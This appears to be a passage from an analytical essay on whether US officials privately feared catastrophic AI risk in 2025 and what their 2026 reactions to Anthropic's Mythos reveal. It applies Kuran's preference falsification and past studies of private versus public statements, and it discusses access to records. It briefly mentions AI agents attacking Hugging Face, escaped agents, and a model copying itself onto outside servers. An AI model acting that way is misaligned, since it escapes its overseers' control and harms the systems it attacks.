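After meeting Xi in November, Trump did tell a Fox News reporter something B might say: "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes." He said the two countries would work on them together. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as open to regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". This second cost would remain even if China bound its own companies. If the two governments agree on a duty for developers and Trump still rejects it, observers won't know whether he thinks the danger is small or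 the cost is too high.

The agreement on military decisions is more useful as evidence about one fear, that AI could start a war nobody wanted. In 2024 Trump had imagined a fake video starting a nuclear war, and a human check on military decisions might help prevent such a war. But he gave up little by agreeing, and he could have wanted the check because machines make mistakes, without expecting one to act against its operators.

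### Scoring the five explanations

Each explanation of the change in 2025 implies something about how the same officials should have reacted in 2026.

| Explanation | Prediction for 2026 | Result on cyber misuse | Result on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials had lowered their estimates | Strong evidence surprises them, and policy follows it | Good | Poor |
| They ranked the risk lower | Little surprise, cheap precautions, retreat when the race is at stake | Mixed | Mixed |
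| They believed in some risks only | Action on misuse, dismissal of loss of control | Good | Fairly good |
| They doubted the remedies | No return to remedies they had rejected | Poor | Unclear |
| New officials had always had low estimates | Strong evidence surprises them, or newer appointees change the policy | Good | Mixed |

If officials had lowered their estimates of catastrophic risk in 2025, that would explain their alarm over Mythos. An official who had decided that the models were fairly harmless would have had to reconsider, and several officials acted as though they were reconsidering. But such an official should also have reconsidered after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and Trump still dismissed the idea of an AI takeover after that attack. None of the senior officials quoted in 2026 said they had once feared a catastrophe, stopped fearing it and then started again.

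The explanation that officials ranked the risk lower fits the form of the policy very well. Trump cancelled an order because of China, accepted one that placed lighter demands on companies, and left the accord voluntary. The explanation fits officials' surprise less well, because someone who had quietly expected dangerous models should have had a plan, and Mint describes the response as chaotic, with officials competing to control it. This counts only a little against the explanation, since people can expect a danger and still be unprepared when it arrives early. The word "hoax" is a bigger problem, because Trump could have defended his policy by pointing to China, as he did in May, without denying the danger.

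Selective belief fits the evidence from 2026 best. It correctly predicts the cyber test in the June order, the Justice Department task force on misuse and a president who laughs off the idea of robots taking over. The accord and the review of "model control" fit less well, unless officials see escaped agents as a cybersecurity problem. Selective belief also explains the quick response to Mythos, since the AI Action Plan had already named cyberattacks as a risk to test for.

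Doubt about remedies doesn't explain the administration's record on testing well. In 2025 the administration threw out Biden's system for reporting test results to the government, and in 2026 it built a voluntary system for testing models before release. Officials who doubted the value of testing would be unlikely to build such a system just because the danger grew. Doubt about remedies fits better with the June order, which rules out compulsory licensing, and with Vance's remark about the Trojan horse. Officials may have doubted regulation by law but still thought tests were worth running.

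The events of 2026 can't show whether the new officials lowered their estimates of the risk or always had low ones, because both possibilities predict almost the same response. An official who puts the risk at 0.4% should react to Mythos in the same way whether he has always done so or arrived at that number in 2024. New appointments explain some of the later policy, since Clayton only became intelligence chief in July. Sacks had left his post before the response to Mythos began, but Trump, Vance and Lutnick were in office before and after it.

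### Voters and companies changed too

A skeptic can object that 2026 wasn't a clean test of what officials had believed, because other things changed along with the evidence of danger. Voters turned against data centers and pressed lawmakers to slow AI down. In September, several heads of AI companies called for slower development, which made it easier for the White House to ask them for promises. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. Officials whose beliefs hadn't changed since 2025 might have signed the same accord because it had become popular and the companies were willing.

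The objection is strongest for the measures from September on. An official who worried only about votes would want a voluntary accord with famous executives, signed five weeks before an election. The announcement of the Force also fits the objection, since Trump promised that the Force would talk to consumer groups and religious organizations.

This explanation is weaker for April and June. Vance became concerned after a White House briefing on what the models could do, and Lutnick's letter followed a specific report of a way around Fable's safeguards. Platformer noted a public backlash by early May, but the public was angry about data centers and other signs of the industry's power. A license requirement for foreign users of Fable would have done nothing about those. The timing suggests officials were reacting to what they had learned about hacking.

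Some companies wanted more oversight, but many lobbied for a shorter review, and allies of the administration attacked Hassett's comparison with drugs. If public opinion pushed the policy one way and lobbying pushed it the other, an outsider can't separate their effects from the effect of officials' beliefs.

### How far back does a belief from 2026 reach?

Suppose Vance now puts the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at about 4%. (All these numbers are invented.) To work out what he thought in early 2025, an outsider would need to know how much the evidence since then had changed his mind. If it doubled his odds, he started at about 2%, like Official B, and if it multiplied them by ten, he started at about 0.4%, like Official A. Mythos might plausibly have had either effect, depending on what he had expected models to be able to do by 2026.

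Platformer may be right that officials realized in 2026 that the concerns, at least about hacking, were justified, but some might already have half-expected this.

Dismissing the risk in 2026 can be better evidence of what an official believed in 2025 than expressing alarm about it. Between early 2025 and September 2026, the public evidence on loss of control mostly pointed toward more danger. If Trump sincerely thought after that that an AI takeover was a fantasy, he probably didn't think it more likely in 2025. This inference would fail if he had picked up the word "hoax" as a slogan, or if someone had given him reassuring information that outsiders haven't seen. It also can't establish that he ever lowered his estimate, because he may never have worried about a takeover.

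## Did officials say something different in private?

Almost nothing that senior American officials said in private about catastrophic AI risk in 2025 seems to have become public. The best-known private remarks are Vance's warnings to AI company chiefs in April 2026, which sound much like what he had told a newspaper columnist a year earlier. The fullest inside account comes from Dean Ball, who drafted the AI Action Plan. He mostly describes how much his colleagues expected AI to change the world, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

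### Why people say one thing and think another

Officials A and B could sign the same repeal and give the same speech about China. But if B told a friend in private that he put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and couldn't say so at work, an outsider who heard about it could tell the two apart.

The economist Timur Kuran studied this kind of gap in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He uses the term "preference falsification" for people misstating what they want because of how others would react to the truth. In his account, people deciding what to say in public weigh their effect on the group's decision, the rewards and punishments from others, and the satisfaction of speaking their mind. One voice rarely changes a decision, so the rewards and punishments often determine what people say. People can misstate what they think is true for the same reasons, which Kuran calls "knowledge falsification".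 An official who hid a high estimate of the risk would be falsifying knowledge in this sense.

In March 2025, Vance privately questioned a policy he was willing to support, though it concerned air strikes in Yemen, not AI. He was writing to other officials in a group chat on the messaging app Signal, to which Mike Waltz, then national security adviser, had accidentally added the editor of The Atlantic. Vance wrote that he thought they were making a mistake and that there was a strong argument for waiting a month, but that he was willing to support the team and "keep these concerns to myself". After the chat came out, his spokesman said that Vance fully supported the administration's foreign policy. Since Vance was willing to stand behind a policy he doubted, his speeches on AI could leave out doubts too, but the chat doesn't show that they did.

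Kuran also explains how public opinion can change suddenly when private opinion has hardly changed. Suppose ten officials all worry about AI, but most will say so only after enough colleagues have. One speaks up regardless. Two will speak once two colleagues have. Six others need three, four, five, six, seven and eight colleagues to speak first, and the last will never speak. At first, an outsider hears only one worried official. Then one of the two officials waiting for two colleagues decides that one is enough. She speaks, the other follows, and each new speaker prompts the next until nine of the ten have spoken.

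Something like this could have happened in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model got officials talking about testing. Mythos would have seemed to persuade nearly everyone, even though only one person had changed, and she had only become braver. It would have looked the same if Mythos really had persuaded them. Private remarks from 2025 could settle which happened.

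Officials aren't necessarily honest in private, though. Kuran defines a private opinion as what someone thinks apart from any pressure, and people inside the White House face plenty of pressure. Dean Ball left the government in August 2025 and soon afterward said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, that a staffer's job is to achieve the president's objectives. Someone who disagrees with the president may have more to lose by saying so in front of the boss than in front of a stranger. Officials can also have reasons to exaggerate their fears in private. For example, one who wants a bigger budget for testing AI models has a reason to sound more frightened in a budget meeting than he is. If his private and public statements differ, he wasn't candid in at least one of them, but finding out which takes more work.

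### Two ways to measure the gap

The best-known attempt to measure a gap between private and public statements is a 2017 study of what ExxonMobil said about climate change between 1977 and 2014, by Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard. The company had challenged its critics to read all of the documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes read 187 of them: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed articles, 47 other publications and 36 New York Times advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion columns).

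They read each document for its position on several claims, including whether climate change is real and caused by humans. A document could acknowledge the claim, doubt it, do both or take no position. They also allowed for reasonable doubt, since a scientist writing in 1980 had good reason to be less sure than one writing in 2005. With that allowance, 80% of the internal papers and 83% of the peer-reviewed articles acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials acknowledged it, while 81% expressed doubt.

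ExxonMobil objected that the study had mixed up Exxon and Mobil, which merged only in 1999. Many of the advertorials were Mobil's, while the internal papers came mainly from Exxon, so part of the gap between them might have reflected disagreement between the two companies. In 2020 Supran and Oreskes separated the companies, added more documents and concluded that each had misled the public.

The same objection would apply to comparing a worried memo from a CAISI scientist with a cheerful speech by Lutnick. The two could differ because Lutnick hid what he thought, or because he and the scientist disagreed. Even the ExxonMobil study shows what the company knew and what it told the public, not what any one executive believed.

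Researchers who want to know how a leader sees the world usually have only his speeches, which other people may have written. In 2009, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon compared the public and private statements of one leader, John F. Kennedy, to learn when public statements are good enough evidence.

He used a method called operational code analysis, which works from verbs. A program picks out what the speaker says that he and others do, and sorts the actions into cooperative ones, such as promising or rewarding, and hostile ones, such as threatening or punishing. One of the scores shows how friendly the speaker thinks the political world is. If a speech describes other people's actions as cooperative 60 times and hostile 40 times, the score is (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.2. If the same man's private remarks had 30 cooperative actions and 70 hostile ones, his private score would be −0.4,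 and the speech would have given a misleading picture of him. (These counts are invented.)

Kennedy's public and private scores broadly agreed, so his speeches were a fair guide to his general outlook. This is a reason not to assume that every speech hides what the speaker believes. But a leader could be open about whether he sees the world as hostile and still hide his view of one awkward danger. The scores also don't include probabilities, so they might not distinguish Official A from Official B, who could use the same verbs.

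Neither design would work on the officials of 2025 yet. Supran and Oreskes needed many internal documents about the same claim as the advertisements. They also needed a scientific consensus to judge the doubts against, and there is none on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Renshon needed many private remarks by one person, and Kennedy left an unusual number because he secretly taped many of his meetings. The equivalent for Vance would be dozens of private conversations about AI from 2025. Outsiders have only second-hand reports of one or two phone calls from 2026.

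### Vance's calls with the company chiefs

The Wall Street Journal described the April 2026 call in a story that Mint republished. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were on the call. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also took part. According to the story, Vance was alarmed and said that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants with cyberattacks that local governments weren't equipped to handle. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives.

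The Journal attributed Vance's words to unnamed "people familiar with the matter." Apart from one phrase, the passage is about towns that can't defend themselves against hacking. That phrase describes the models themselves as threatening to start the attacks, which might suggest that Vance was worried about AI acting alone, but the wording is the reporters' paraphrase.

There may have been an earlier call. On 10 April, CNA's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that Vance and Bessent had questioned company chiefs a week before the release. The chiefs listed included the heads of two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, but not Musk. TheWrap places the call described by the Journal in the same week as news that unauthorized users had got into Mythos, which would have been after the release.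 If there were two calls, Vance was asking about the security of AI models before the public had heard of Mythos, so he wasn't just responding to news coverage.

Vance's alarm on the April 2026 call is weak evidence that he had been hiding a fear in 2025, because he had voiced a similar fear publicly that year. In a May 2025 interview in Rome, he told Ross Douthat that cybersecurity and safe bank accounts could disappear "very soon". On the call he worried about banks again, and also about hospitals and water plants. These worries contrast with his Paris speech, but the speech and the Rome interview were both public.

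He also had a reason to sound alarmed on the call, because he was asking competitors to cooperate and an emergency is a good argument for that. His alarm is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of what he believed than if he had expressed it to someone he wanted nothing from. But it probably wasn't only a negotiating tactic, since a White House briefing on what the models could do had helped bring on his concern.

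### What Ball said about his colleagues

In the August 2025 interview, host Nathan Labenz asked Ball how "AGI pilled" the federal government was, meaning how far its people believed that human-level AI was coming and would change everything. Ball answered that a good number of people in the administration were convinced AI would be "super transformative", while a good number of others thought it would "peter out" and prove to be hype. He couldn't give a ratio, because the people he worked with were probably more convinced than the rest.

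Someone who expects AI progress to stall should think an AI catastrophe unlikely, at least one that requires much stronger models than today's. Ball's account therefore suggests that a fair number of officials in 2025 thought such a catastrophe unlikely. It is weaker evidence about officials who expected AI to be transformative. Sacks thought AI would be powerful and still argued that the doomers had been wrong.

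Ball also described a change on the political right that doesn't fit the idea that estimates of the risk fell. A year earlier, he said, many people there would have dismissed loss of control and alignment as "lefty doomer stuff". By the summer of 2025, some of them had become interested in those problems because they worried that AI systems would be biased against conservatives. Checking a model for bias means asking what values it has and whether it will do what its owners want, questions AI safety researchers have asked for years. But Ball was talking about the right in general and didn't name any officials. When Labenz asked about Trump, Ball described the president's belief in business and light regulation but didn't say what Trump thought of the danger.

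The man who drafted the plan's clause on AI control research was clearer about his own estimates in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in September 2025. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. He thought the risk of a model going rogue and turning on humanity was "quite low", though not zero, partly because AI would take decades to get enough control over physical systems. His time in government had made him more skeptical of that risk, because the military was having trouble using AI at all. But he considered catastrophic misuse an obvious and real threat. He is the best-documented case of selective belief among the people who worked on the policy, since he believed in one kind of catastrophic risk much more than the other.

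Ball told 80,000 Hours a little about how officials discussed catastrophic and other extreme risks in private. According to Ball, everyone accepted that there were no complete solutions, only a series of "95% solutions", and the question was which risks they were "willing to silently tolerate" after taking certain precautions. People who talk like this believe the danger is above zero and have decided to accept some of it. That sounds like ranking the risk below other goals, but it doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Every government accepts some risk from every danger, including floods and plane crashes, and someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 could talk the same way. Ball didn't say which risks the officials had in mind or who took part.

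By June 2026 he was blunter. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that Washington hadn't been living in a world of advanced AI when he wrote the plan. He had written it for readers at the time, but also for the same people a little later, when they would take AI more seriously and, he hoped, reread it and understand it differently. He said the plan had little on how to govern AI partly because that was Congress's job and partly because of a "tough Overton window within the admin at the time". The Overton window is the range of ideas that people can propose without being dismissed.

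This is the closest the record comes to showing the pressure Kuran describes. Looking back, Ball thought the plan could have said more about what to do when AI became frightening and how not to panic. He didn't say that he had wanted to include this at the time. Still, if staffers wrote only what their colleagues would accept, more people in the White House may have worried about AI than an outsider could have guessed from its documents. Ball didn't say whether an idea was unacceptable because colleagues thought the danger was imaginary or because they hated regulation.

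On another subject, Ball did hold back his main reason. He told 80,000 Hours that he had started writing about AI largely to defend open-source models, which anyone can download and run, because he was afraid that a few companies would otherwise become too powerful. In public he had talked more about innovation, because people were ready to hear that argument. He believed both arguments, so he hadn't lied, but a reader of his early articles would have got his main motive wrong. Officials who talked only about growth in 2025 could also have been holding back their main reasons.

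Ball thought the most senior officials were simply reacting to Mythos. Cabinet secretaries don't read every strategy paper, he said, and when Mythos arrived they felt they had to act immediately. He thought they were reinventing ideas already in the plan, such as outside evaluations and more technical skill in government. His account suggests that they hadn't expected dangerous models soon, rather than that they had expected them and kept quiet.

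### How far to trust these accounts

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that a leak is often an attempt to kill a policy from inside, in which a staffer gives a colleague's unpopular idea to a newspaper so that senior officials will see it and get angry. The Journal's story about Vance came out while the White House was arguing over whether to review new models. Mint reports that some officials feared an overreaction and others resented Cairncross for controlling the response. The same quotation about Vance's alarm could have come from an opponent of the review who wanted the policy to look like panic, or from a supporter who wanted the danger to look real.

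Reporters are also more likely to write about a private conversation if the vice president sounded alarmed than if he sounded calm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Vance had 20 private conversations about AI and sounded alarmed in two of them. If half of the alarmed conversations reach the press but only one in 20 of the calm ones do, there will be, on average, one report of alarm and 0.9 reports of calm. Readers would think he was alarmed about half the time, when the true figure is 10%.

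Platformer wrote that Trump officials commonly believed in early 2025 that people were greatly overstating what AI could do. That agrees with Ball's account, but the column supports it with public remarks by Vance and Sacks, so it isn't separate evidence of what officials said in private. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

A story in which officials were slow to see what was coming also suits Ball and his new employer, OpenAI, which wants the government to listen to people who understand AI. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported the move in June. Ball says he keeps the right to write independently, and Labenz said OpenAI hadn't asked to review the interview before it came out.

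In August 2025, when Ball had just left on good terms with his colleagues and had no job at OpenAI, he already said that many of them thought AI would peter out. His later account is harsher in tone but agrees on that main point, so his new job probably doesn't explain the claim.

How much Ball saw is less certain. According to SmarterX, three anonymous officials told the Post that he had exaggerated his role and that his ideas were regularly ignored. Those officials had a quarrel with him. If they're right, he is a weaker witness to what cabinet secretaries thought, though he could still have known what people at his own level said over lunch.

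### When could the records come out?

Ball's interviews and the reports of Vance's calls are recollections. Emails and memos from 2025 would be better evidence, because the people who wrote them didn't know about Mythos. The date when outsiders can read them depends on where the writer worked.

| Whose records | Route | Earliest date | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, Vance and Sacks at the White House | Presidential Records Act | January 2034 | Confidential advice can stay closed until January 2041 |
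| Kratsios's office and Lutnick's department | Freedom of Information Act | Now | Agencies can withhold drafts and internal advice |
| Any of them, and the AI companies | Congressional subpoena | Now | Claims of executive privilege, and long lawsuits |

The Presidential Records Act makes a president's official papers public property. As the act is written, the National Archives takes them over when he leaves office, and anyone can request them five years later. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so requests for his papers could begin in 2034. He can keep some categories closed for up to 12 years after leaving office, including confidential advice from his aides, where a frank remark about catastrophic AI risk would most likely be. The same rules apply to the vice president's papers.

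Records from Kratsios's office are easier to get because Congress created the office, which makes it an agency that has to answer information requests. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the office couldn't refuse a request just because its director at the time, John Holdren, had kept the emails in a private account. Some of what Kratsios writes purely as an adviser to Trump may still count as presidential. The bigger difficulty is a 25-year exemption for documents that officials write before a decision, which covers the papers in which they would have explained their reasons. Ball said that pretty much everything he worked on all day was "deliberative predecisional drafts".

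Some messages may no longer exist. People contacted Ball on Signal and WhatsApp as well as by email. Officials who use a personal account for government business are supposed to copy the messages to an official account within 20 days, but Waltz had set messages in the Yemen chat to delete automatically.

Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony before 2034, and a committee led by the president's opponents would be more likely to do so. But the White House can claim executive privilege and go to court. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, and he didn't testify until June 2021.

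The AI companies may be a quicker source. Their staff met officials throughout 2025 and presumably took notes, which the White House would find harder to withhold than its own records. The officials' questions would be more useful than what the companies said, since Ball recalls briefings that policy staff had tried to script. If a White House official asked in the summer of 2025 what a company would do about a model that had copied itself onto outside servers, that official had at least thought about loss of control a year before it made the news.
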